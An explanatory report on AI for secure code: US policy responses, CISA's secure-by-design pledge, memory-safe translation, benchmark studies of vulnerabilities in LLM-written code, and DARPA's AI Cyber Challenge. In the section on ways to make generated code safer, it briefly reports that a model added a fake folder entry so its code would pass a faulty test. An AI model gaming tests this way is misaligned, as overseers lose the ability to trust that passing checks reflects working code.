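# Using AI to write and maintain more secure software and hardware

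## The White House's question and the secure-by-design approach

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. Most vulnerabilities start as ordinary programming mistakes, and for decades people have found and repaired them largely by hand, with some help from automated tools. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and generate new text, could change that work because they can write programs, search existing programs for mistakes and propose repairs, although they also make mistakes.

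In 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sought public comment to help it prepare a National AI Strategy. Its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register on 26 May and contained 29 questions, with answers due by 7 July. In question 5, OSTP asked how AI could "be used to generate and maintain more secure software and hardware", including in design, in coding and in dealing with vulnerabilities that remain after deployment. Question 6 was about how AI could quickly find vulnerabilities in existing critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and speed up repairs.

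The security company Trail of Bits gave a sceptical answer to question 5. In *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, Brown and Khlaaf called general language models "poorly suited for secure code generation". They cited a study in which GitHub's coding assistant Copilot produced vulnerable code about 40% of the time, and they blamed the flawed public code from which such models learn. They saw more promise in smaller tasks, such as making code more readable, summarising it for newcomers to a project, and predicting which changes would fail to build. For finding flaws, they preferred specialised models that treat a program as a graph of connected parts. They wrote that language models did no better than guessing on programs that nobody had discussed online. They were judging the models of early 2023, and later systems, including those in the AI Cyber Challenge run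 by the US military's research agency DARPA, have overturned that judgement.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Response and Feedback to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) was more hopeful. The Chamber, a business lobby, thought code generators were immature but expected them to recommend secure coding practices to programmers and flag insecure ones. It also proposed training models on a system's past activity to detect anomalies. Neither answer discussed how AI might help design more secure chips, although the question covered hardware.

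The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, answered only question 6, but two of its points also apply to question 5. IST (2023) warned that junior developers may lack the expertise to notice when AI-written code works but is unsafe. It also doubted that finding vulnerabilities faster would lead to more repairs, because the people who respond to reports were already overloaded.

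The National AI Strategy seems never to have appeared. President Biden instead signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, which gave federal agencies a long list of AI tasks. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) dismissed it as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime". The new plan, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) dates to 23 July 2025, focuses on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

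### A buffer overflow, from flaw to patch

A small example brings in most of the vocabulary. Suppose a program in the language C asks for a user's name and sets aside 64 bytes of memory for it, a fixed-size space that programmers call a buffer. Two lines do the work:

```
char name[64];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters through the zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking whether they fit. A name of 63 characters and its end marker exactly fill the 64-byte buffer. A name of 200 characters overruns it by 137 bytes, which overwrite whatever the program stores next to the buffer. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) compares this kind of error to asking for item number 11 from a list of only 10.

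The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw, lists this one as CWE-120, copying into a buffer without checking the size of the input. If the program were a released product, the flaw, once reported, would also receive a CVE, the public identifier for one specific vulnerability in one product. Thousands of CVEs can share a single CWE number.

An exploit is an input or program that turns the flaw to an attacker's advantage. Near the buffer, a C program usually stores the address where the processor should continue when the current function ends. An attacker who works out the distance from the buffer to that address can send a name long enough to overwrite it, and the processor then runs code the attacker chose. Over the years, makers of compilers and operating systems have added defenses that make an attack harder but leave the flaw in place. These defenses mark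 memory that holds data as non-executable and shuffle the program's memory layout each time it starts. Attackers have learned to get around them by chaining together fragments of the program's own code and by making programs reveal where things lie in memory.

A patch removes the flaw, in this case by checking the name's length before copying it. Even a repair this small can go wrong. A check that rejected every name above 20 characters would stop the overflow but also turn away legitimate users with longer names. A semantically correct patch removes the cause of the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour.

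Two older kinds of tool could find the mistake. Static analysis searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. A static analyser would flag the second line because `strcpy` copies outside data of unknown length into a fixed space. It might also flag the line if earlier code had already limited the length, and such false positives take up developers' time. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer would eventually send a name long enough to crash the program. That input is a proof of vulnerability because it triggers the flaw, showing that it is real. But if the program copied the name only after checking a valid password, a fuzzer might run for weeks without reaching the faulty line.

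### CISA's campaign

Static analysis and fuzzing catch mistakes that programmers have already made. Since April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has pressed software makers to prevent whole classes of flaw before release, a principle known as secure by design. CISA launched the campaign with a white paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, and likened it to the movement for safer cars that followed Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. On its page *Secure by Design*, the agency argues that the burden of security falls too heavily on consumers and small organisations. It wants makers to treat customers' security as a core business requirement and to include features such as multi-factor login at no extra charge. In the `strcpy` example, a company following this principle would ban the function, or choose a language in which the copy cannot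 overrun, rather than hunt for faulty calls one by one.

In May 2024 CISA turned the principle into a pledge for makers of business software. GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge* counted Microsoft and Google among the first signers. The text of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication
- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of at least one whole class
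- easier installation of patches
- a published policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- accurate and timely CVE records
- logs that help customers detect intrusions

Companies that sign CISA's pledge promise a good-faith effort within a year. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it, and each company may choose how to measure its progress. Counting CVEs would not reliably show progress, since CISA warns that a company that looks harder for a class of flaw may report more of them for a while.

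The campaign continued after its leaders left CISA in the spring of 2025, by which time Cybersecurity Dive reported that its pledge had more than 250 signers. CISA was still inviting companies to join in January 2026, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives a figure of 367 for June. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that two of the former leaders, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, had founded their own organisation to continue the work.

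Evidence that the secure-by-design pledge has worked is harder to find than companies that have signed it. In August 2026 CISA published a review of the vulnerabilities of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) summarises. In CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, 41.5% of entries belong to types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organisational culture and slow adoption of secure by design more than technical difficulty. Help Net Security objects that the agency did not explain why years of voluntary pledges had achieved so little. The 41.5% figure covers signers and non-signers together, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed how signers behaved.

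### The federal pilot

Executive Order 14110 also told the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, to test AI for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government systems. CISA ran the trial from late 2023 to early 2024 and describes it in *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*. The agency wanted to know whether detection products that use AI, especially language models, work better than those that don't. It tested the products during security assessments of other federal bodies' networks and in a controlled environment.

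The findings went to the White House on 26 July 2024 and were lukewarm. AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Some products took analysts a long time to learn and offered an improvement that "may be negligible", and some behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA's public summary omits detection rates and product names. The pilot included only products available by the end of 2023, so it is now a historical baseline and a poor guide to current models. The Defense Department ran a parallel pilot on national security networks and also reported its findings, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

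By 2026 the government's concern had shifted from whether AI could find flaws to how to handle all the flaws it was finding. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, meant to relieve the overload on responders that IST had warned about in 2023. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that AI developers and infrastructure operators can voluntarily use it to avoid duplicate scanning, confirm flaws and decide which patches come first. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the scheme could help organisations set priorities.

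### Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages

The flaw in the example is a memory-safety vulnerability, the class of flaw that CISA most wants to eliminate. In 2023, CISA and its partner agencies in five countries noted that these vulnerabilities made up about 70% of Microsoft's CVEs from 2006 to 2018 and about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser. They urged every software maker to publish a plan for moving to memory-safe languages, which by default prevent programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), a joint effort with the National Security Agency, repeats the advice.

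Rust is the usual candidate to replace C. A buffer in Rust carries its length, and the program checks each access against that length unless the compiler can rule out an error beforehand. A Rust program given the 200-character name would report an error or stop instead of writing into neighbouring memory. Another common source of exploits in C is the use of memory after it has been released. The Rust compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and refuses to build a program that uses memory after its owner has released it.

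New code can be written in Rust from the start, but converting old code is expensive. There is a lot of it, in phones, spacecraft and long-lived military systems, and C leaves out information that Rust requires. A C pointer holds only an address. It does not record how much memory lies behind that address or which part of the program must release it, so a translator has to work this out from how the whole program behaves. Programmers can skip that step by marking Rust code as "unsafe", which lets them handle bare addresses as in C, but the old flaws can then carry over. Companies also have to retrain staff and deal with outside libraries that remain in C. CPO Magazine reports that the 2025 guidance treats a full rewrite as often impractical and recommends memory-safe languages for new components first. In August 2026, Help Net Security still described rewriting large C and C++ codebases as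 an expensive undertaking of several years.

Many people saw AI as a way to avoid this cost. A separate federal request on open-source security drew 107 submissions by November 2023, whose proposals included translating open-source libraries into memory-safe languages and researching AI for secure development (White House, 2024). DARPA (2024) combined the two ideas in a programme called Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR). ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust* quotes the programme's manager, Dan Wallach, describing chatbot translations of that time as "often very good, but not always". *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) announced that a team from four universities had received $5 million for the work.

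The most striking evidence on how much work a rewrite takes comes from outside that programme. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Until 2026 it was written largely in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that he had ported about 535,000 lines of it to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read with care, so the work shifts from writing the new code to checking it. The Rust compiler does part of the checking automatically, because it enforces the memory rules in all code not marked unsafe. Tests are needed to check that the new program still does what the old one did, and much old C code has few of them.

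Bun is an encouraging case, but it was easier to translate than a 30-year-old C program would be. Zig programs usually store a buffer's length alongside its address, so the translator has less to guess than with C. Speed is also not a measure of how many vulnerabilities the port removed. And Bun runs JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, a C++ engine that was not part of the 535,000 lines of Zig.

A successful translation into safe Rust removes buffer overflows, reads beyond the end of a buffer and uses of released memory. According to GrammaTech (2024), a company that makes software-analysis tools, it does not remove logical errors such as wrong assumptions about inputs, faults in the compiler or the hardware, or mistakes programmers make inside unsafe code. In its 2026 review, CISA attributes much real-world exploitation to memory-safety failures and to logical errors such as injection flaws,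 poor input validation, path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside its proper folder) and broken access control. If the C program pastes the user's name into a database command, an attacker can type a command in place of a name, and a faithful Rust translation will run it just as the original did. That flaw needs a different remedy, such as the parametrised queries CISA recommends in its pledge, which keep the user's input separate from the command.

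## How secure is the code that language models write?

A 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues found that 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote was vulnerable, a figure Trail of Bits has cited. Perry and colleagues later found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and examines how models have changed since. Both early studies tested assistants that are long out of date, so their results no longer describe the tools developers use.

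### Two tests for every program

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so useless code can pass a test that checks only security. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) criticise most earlier research on secure code generation for testing security and functionality on different sets of tasks. *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark used for several of the results below, tests each program for both.

The benchmark's 119 tasks cover 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task, the model receives part of a source file, with a comment describing what a function should do, and writes the function's body. A functional test then checks the code's output on ordinary inputs, and an attack test runs the code on an input designed to trigger the flaw. For the 64-byte name buffer described earlier, the functional test would supply a few normal names and the attack test a 200-character name.

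Researchers summarise the results with two measures, both based on the programs that work but fail the attack test. The functionality-security gap is the share of all programs that fall into this group, and the conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that do.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 90 work and 72 also resist attack. The gap between those two shares is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18, and the rate of insecure programs among those that work is 18/90 = 0.20. Suppose a later version writes 100 programs that all work, of which 80 resist attack. The rate is still 0.20, but the gap has widened to 0.20, even though the number of secure programs has risen from 72 to 80.

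### Newer models are safer, but a gap remains

In October 2026 Santos de Moura and colleagues published results on this benchmark for 32 models from seven families. Five of the families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) have public weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run those models. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private. The researchers tested three successive versions of each family's main model, plus smaller, cheaper models where they existed. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 across all models. The prompts did not mention security, because developers' prompts often don't either.

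In every model family, the newest main model wrote more programs that both worked and resisted attack than the oldest one did. Every family still had a gap between writing programs that work and writing programs that also resist attack. On a single attempt, the gap for the newest main models ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap started at 0.30 with GPT-4o, and all of the improvement came with GPT-5, the version before GPT-5.6 Sol. Families with public weights did not do consistently worse than the others. Smaller models usually matched larger ones in the same family, but in eight of the nine cases where they differed significantly, the smaller model had the wider gap.

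The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure can be misleading by itself. It barely changed between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Dividing the gap by the share that worked gives the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working programs that are vulnerable. That rate fell from roughly 44% to 30%.

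Language models still introduce some flaws about as often as they used to. One is log injection. A typical log records one event per line, so if a program copies a user's text into the log without removing line breaks, an attacker can type a line break followed by a forged entry. Avoiding this takes a single step, yet nearly all working programs from every model family had the flaw. Failing to remove line breaks also causes HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses them to add instructions to a web server's reply. Only OpenAI's models have become much better at avoiding response splitting. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's newest models have lost part of that gain.

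Upgrading to a newer model can also bring flaws back. In one task, a program has to search a text for whatever the user types. Older models wrote code that searched for the exact words. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the user's words as a regular expression, a kind of search pattern that can sometimes take extremely long to match. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the computer. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 flaw types that caused the most trouble. Several flaw types were tested with only one or two tasks, so these reversals may not hold more widely, but they are reason enough to rerun security tests after changing models.

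Security also depends on the programming language and its libraries. Many websites give users a signed token as proof of identity and check the signature when the token comes back. The check is insecure if it doesn't restrict which signing algorithm it accepts. In Go, 73% of working programs failed the attack test for this flaw. In Python only 4% did, because the library won't decode a token until the programmer names an algorithm. Python did worse on programs that load YAML files. The Python tasks import an unsafe loader, most models used it, and 80% of working programs were vulnerable. JavaScript's loader is safe by default, and no working JavaScript program was vulnerable. Safe library defaults are a small-scale form of secure by design, and they protect code whether a person or a model writes it.

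In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had earlier run the same benchmark on four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. With ten attempts per task, the newest versions had gaps of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25 respectively. GPT and Claude improved more than the title suggests. By the paper's estimates, GPT's gap shrank by about 22 points over the four versions and Claude's by 13. Cannavale and colleagues call this progress marginal, at about five points, but that figure covers only the first upgrade. Llama's gap did not shrink significantly. Because Llama was the only family in the study with public weights, they suspected that such models were stagnating in general, but the five other families that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested did improve.

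One recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has nearly closed the gap on this benchmark between code that works and code that is also secure. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, gave it the tasks without any security instruction. They found that 84.7% of its programs worked and 81.2% both worked and resisted attack. In the same experiment, 29% of the working programs from four open models were vulnerable, so a lenient set-up does not explain the result. But they sampled only five programs per task, and the tasks have been public since January 2025, so the model may have been trained on them.

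### Veracode's flat pass rate

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found worse results. The company has tested more than 100 models, and their average security pass rate was 55% in its first report and 56% in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the latest round, at 68%. As in the other studies, the prompts did not mention security.

Much of this flatness comes from which flaws Veracode tests. It uses 80 tasks, 20 for each of four types of flaw. Across all models, the pass rate is 87% for weak cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, in which user input becomes part of a database command. It is only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which user input becomes part of a web page, and 12% for log injection. A model that always avoided the first two flaws and always made the last two would score 50%, and six of the 11 latest models scored between 50% and 53%.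 The average can stay flat while models improve on flaws that Veracode does not test.

Veracode blames an architectural limit, because a model writing a single function lacks the context to determine whether a variable holds text from an outsider and needs cleaning. Santos de Moura and colleagues think models can avoid such flaws but need training on them. GPT-5's partial success with HTTP response splitting supports their view, because the model had equally little context and the fix is the same, removing line breaks.

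Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code, and it tested the code with its own scanner. That scanner uses static analysis, which can disagree with an attack test. It can flag safe code, as in the `strcpy` example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 89 static-analysis alerts in Java projects by hand for *RealSec-bench* and found that only 44.9% were correct. A scanner can also miss a flaw that matches none of its rules. In one set of Copilot programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, a scanner found the expected flaw in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

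An attack test avoids these false alarms because it triggers the flaw. But it covers only the attacks its author thought of, so a program that passes may still be vulnerable to others. Veracode also checks that the code compiles, but not that it works as intended.

### Comparison with human programmers

People write insecure code too, and none of the figures so far compares them with models on the same tasks. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) make the best comparison in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They collected 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects, and had three AI models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, write a function from the description attached to each one. They then ran a static analyser on the human and AI versions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security finding.

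| Language | Human code | AI code (lowest to highest of three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

The AI models did worse than people in Java, somewhat worse in Python and about the same in C. In Python, code from OpenAI's model had about six times as many findings of command injection as people's code. This flaw lets an attacker run operating-system commands. In C, all three models produced fewer buffer overflows than people did but more race conditions, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

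These rates come entirely from a static scan, and such scans make errors. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, and Improta and colleagues think the AI functions often left out error handling and input checks. Shorter functions give a scanner fewer lines to flag, so similar rates per function can hide a higher rate per line. The scanner also cannot analyze broken code, and 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or malformed, so its 6.7% rate in C looks better than it should. The study did not test whether the AI functions did the same job as the human ones.

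The models in the main comparison are also old. Improta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third of them. They had chosen those tasks because earlier versions of the code had many problems, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with people on ordinary code.

Studies of real projects add little on this point. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, but that share depends on how much of the code people wrote, so it does not show how often either people or AI introduce vulnerabilities. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares accepted changes by agents and people. The rates at which the two groups introduced bugs differed significantly in only one quarter of the period. These figures include bugs of every kind, not just vulnerabilities,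 and leave out changes that reviewers rejected. On this evidence, older models wrote riskier Java than people did, but current models have not yet been compared with people.

### Ways to make generated code safer

Asking for secure code is the simplest remedy, but it achieves little. Al Mamun and Uddin tested it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the benchmark's tasks. The request raised the share of programs that resisted attack from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that did both rose by only 1.2 points, to 87.9%. Wang and colleagues tested models from around early 2025 and found that general security guidelines often stopped Java code from compiling and did not reliably prevent flaws.

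Another approach is to look up the CWE entries relevant to a task and add them to the prompt. This can also make a model overcautious. In one task from Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, models had to write a function that stores values such as a browser's list of preferred languages. With the retrieved guidance, a Qwen model wrote code that blocked the dangerous line breaks, but in four of five attempts the code also rejected valid lists of more than one language. Across the four open models, such guidance raised resistance to attack from 54% to 70% and cut the share of working programs from 73% to just under 70%. The guidance was still worthwhile, since the share of programs that both worked and resisted attack rose from 52% to 62%.

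For Sonnet 5.5, the same experiment gave these results over all 119 tasks:

| Help given to the model | Works | Resists attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Retrieved descriptions of flaws | 89.6% | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| Retrieved examples of vulnerable and repaired code | 72.8% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| Review by a second AI agent | 89.9% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.1% |

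SecGent, the researchers' own system, first has a model generate an insecure solution to the task, which makes the relevant CWE entries easier to find. An AI agent then writes one functional test and one security test. Next, a second agent writes the program without access to the tests and gets up to two chances to repair it. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program passes a test it previously failed and still passes any it previously passed.

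These repairs mostly helped by making broken programs work. Of the 71 programs that passed both of the benchmark's tests only after a repair, 66 had not worked before. A wrong test can also make code worse. One test expected a folder's own name to appear in the list of its contents, and the model added a fake entry to pass the test. SecGent's creators measured its lead themselves, on single functions, so the result needs an independent trial on larger programs.

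Running tests is a more dependable way to check whether code is secure than asking the model how sure it is. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three small or older models to estimate the chance that their own code was secure. The models were generally overconfident. Using these estimates to choose which programs to repair improved security only a little, and the repairs often broke working code.

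Companies could instead train models to write secure code, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend a training method called SafeCoder, which they say improves security without harming functionality. *CWEval* reports that a model trained with SafeCoder wrote code that was both working and secure much less often than the original model did.

### Hardware

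All of these tests concern software, but engineers also design chips by writing code. They use a hardware description language such as Verilog, which describes a circuit's storage cells, the connections between them and what changes at each tick of the clock. Software then turns that code into a layout that a factory makes in silicon. A mistake in the code can be a vulnerability, for example if it lets any program read the storage cell that holds an encryption key. The maker can't rewire a finished chip. It can sometimes work around the flaw in firmware, the software built into a device, though this often slows the chip down. Otherwise, it has to replace the chip.

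The evidence on AI and secure chip design is thin. In *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), Pinckney and colleagues tested models on 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models of the time solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. That score measures whether a design works, not whether it resists attack. Ahmad and colleagues studied security more directly in *On Hardware Security Bug Code Fixes by Prompting Large Language Models* (2024). They gave several models 15 pieces of Verilog with security flaws, and every flaw was repaired by at least one model. The researchers had already identified the flaws, so the models did not have to find them. Both studies predate current models, and neither measures how often a model introduces vulnerabilities when it designs a chip.

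## How automated systems find and fix flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Safer code generation does not fix the flaws in software already in use. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether computers could find and repair such flaws without human help. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, had set a similar task on simplified programs made for the event. The new contest used real open-source software and gave teams access to language models.

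Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities by itself. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models, and the rules banned all human interaction. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by the organisers and members of three finalist teams, gives the fullest account.

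The scored round had 48 challenges from 24 projects written in C or Java, among them curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. The organisers planted 63 flaws in them. In 16 challenges, the systems had to search a whole project. In the other 32, they looked for flaws in a new change to the code, as a project might when checking a programmer's latest work. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole project and six for a change.

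### From source code to tested patch

One of the flaws planted in curl closely resembles the earlier `strcpy` example. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes it in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). The organisers added code that reads a line called X-Powered-By from a web server's reply and copies its value, however long, into a 64-byte buffer.

To find a flaw like this, a cyber reasoning system first builds the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program and report the location when, for instance, it writes past the end of a buffer. It then fuzzes the program using the organisers' test harnesses, small programs that pass each generated input to one part of the project. A fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps those that reach new code, but it could take a long time to produce a valid reply containing the exact name X-Powered-By. Six of the seven teams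 therefore had language models read the code and create starting inputs for the fuzzer, usually by writing a short Python script that generates them. Some systems asked the model for more inputs when the fuzzer got stuck.

Five teams also had a model build a proof of vulnerability directly. In most of these systems, the model first identifies a suspicious line of code, such as the copy into the 64-byte buffer, often with help from static analysis. An AI agent then writes an input, runs it and revises it, using evidence such as a record of which lines ran. Three teams split this work between two agents, one to reach the suspicious line and another to make it fail. In the curl example, a reply with a short X-Powered-By value would reach the line, and a value longer than 64 bytes would trigger the flaw.

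Fuzzers and models can also share their results. Five teams gave the model's inputs to the fuzzer, including those that hadn't caused a crash, because an input that reaches the right code may need only a small change to cause one. Three teams also told the model which code the fuzzer had reached.

One flaw can cause thousands of crashes, so the system groups them, usually by comparing which functions were running when the program stopped. It then works on a patch:

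1. A model uses the crash report and the surrounding code to work out the root cause.
2. The model writes a patch.
3. The system rebuilds the program and reruns the proof of vulnerability, which should no longer cause a crash.
4. The system runs the project's own tests to check that the patch has not broken anything else.
5. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
6. The system removes duplicates. If one patch stops several proofs, they probably share a cause and need only that patch.

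Shellphish, which finished fifth, also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for ways around the repair. Three teams sometimes wrote patches without a proof, which can help when a flaw is easy to see but hard to trigger. A patch can pass all these checks and still be semantically incorrect, so the organisers also reviewed patches by hand.

### Many methods or a fixed workflow

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the competition with a system called Atlantis. It ran many methods in parallel because each might catch something the others missed. It had separate modules for C and Java and another that handled both. For C programs, it ran three main fuzzers side by side and let them exchange inputs. Eight patching agents of different designs tried to repair each flaw, and the system stopped once any of them produced a valid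 patch. The team also gave each challenge its own group of machines, so that a failure in one would not stop the rest.

Atlantis generated 1,003 proofs of vulnerability, and 118 of them passed the organisers' automatic check. In the surviving logs, 84 of the 118 came from the module that handled both languages. The specialised modules found most of the others, which gives some support for running several methods at once.

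Trail of Bits, which had answered OSTP so sceptically in 2023, came second with Buttercup. Its designers divided the job into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools did badly. Their rule, stated in Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), was "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" Buttercup used standard fuzzers and added inputs written by a model. Its patching agents identified the cause of a flaw, chose a repair strategy and wrote the code, in that order, and another agent reviewed failed attempts. Ordinary program code, rather than a model, mostly determined which agent ran next.

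Buttercup also used cheaper models. Based on figures in Trail of Bits (2025), it cost $181 per point scored, against $263 for Atlantis. Theori, which placed third, spent $151 per point with a design that gave its AI agents much more freedom, so a team could keep costs down without a fixed workflow.

### How the scoring worked

A proof of vulnerability earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6, depending on how quickly the system submitted it. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static-analysis alert was real. They could bundle a proof, a patch and an alert for the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points if the bundle was correct and could lose as many if it was wrong. The organisers based these scores on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

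They then reduced each challenge's total according to the share of submissions that were correct. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report match the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of correct submissions. At 90% accuracy the multiplier is 0.9999, so the penalty is negligible. At 50% it is about 0.94, and at 40% about 0.87. A system could therefore afford a few mistakes but not a flood of bad patches.

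Theori submitted 63 patches, of which 20 were correct. Without the accuracy penalty it would have beaten Trail of Bits, but it finished 8.7 points behind and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The table shows all seven teams, based on counts from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Patches submitted | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 37 | $103,300 |
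| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | $7,800 |

The systems proved real flaws as well as planted ones. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the 28 flaws proved by the fourth-placed team were previously unknown. The scoring favoured complete repairs over long lists of flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta but finished sixth, largely because a bug in its system stopped it from submitting most of its patches.

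### Results and costs

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Two sets of percentages have been published for these results. Carney's award presentation, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, said that the systems found 77% of 70 planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although the agency's announcement describes it as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

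In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), and a patch took two hours on average. Better systems explain only part of this large improvement. The final also used different flaws, gave teams much more computing power, and accepted patches for flaws that the team itself had not proved, which the semifinal did not. The semifinal drew on only five projects, and DARPA (2024) reported one real flaw, in the database program SQLite.

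In the final, DARPA counted 18 real, previously unknown flaws and 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. Engineers later reproduced 27 candidate findings, but Woeste's *Hack to the Future* explains that some turned out not to be security problems. For example, Apache POI, which reads Office documents, warns users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so an input that only causes an error does not count as a vulnerability. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found one of the 27, but the affected project had not fixed it.

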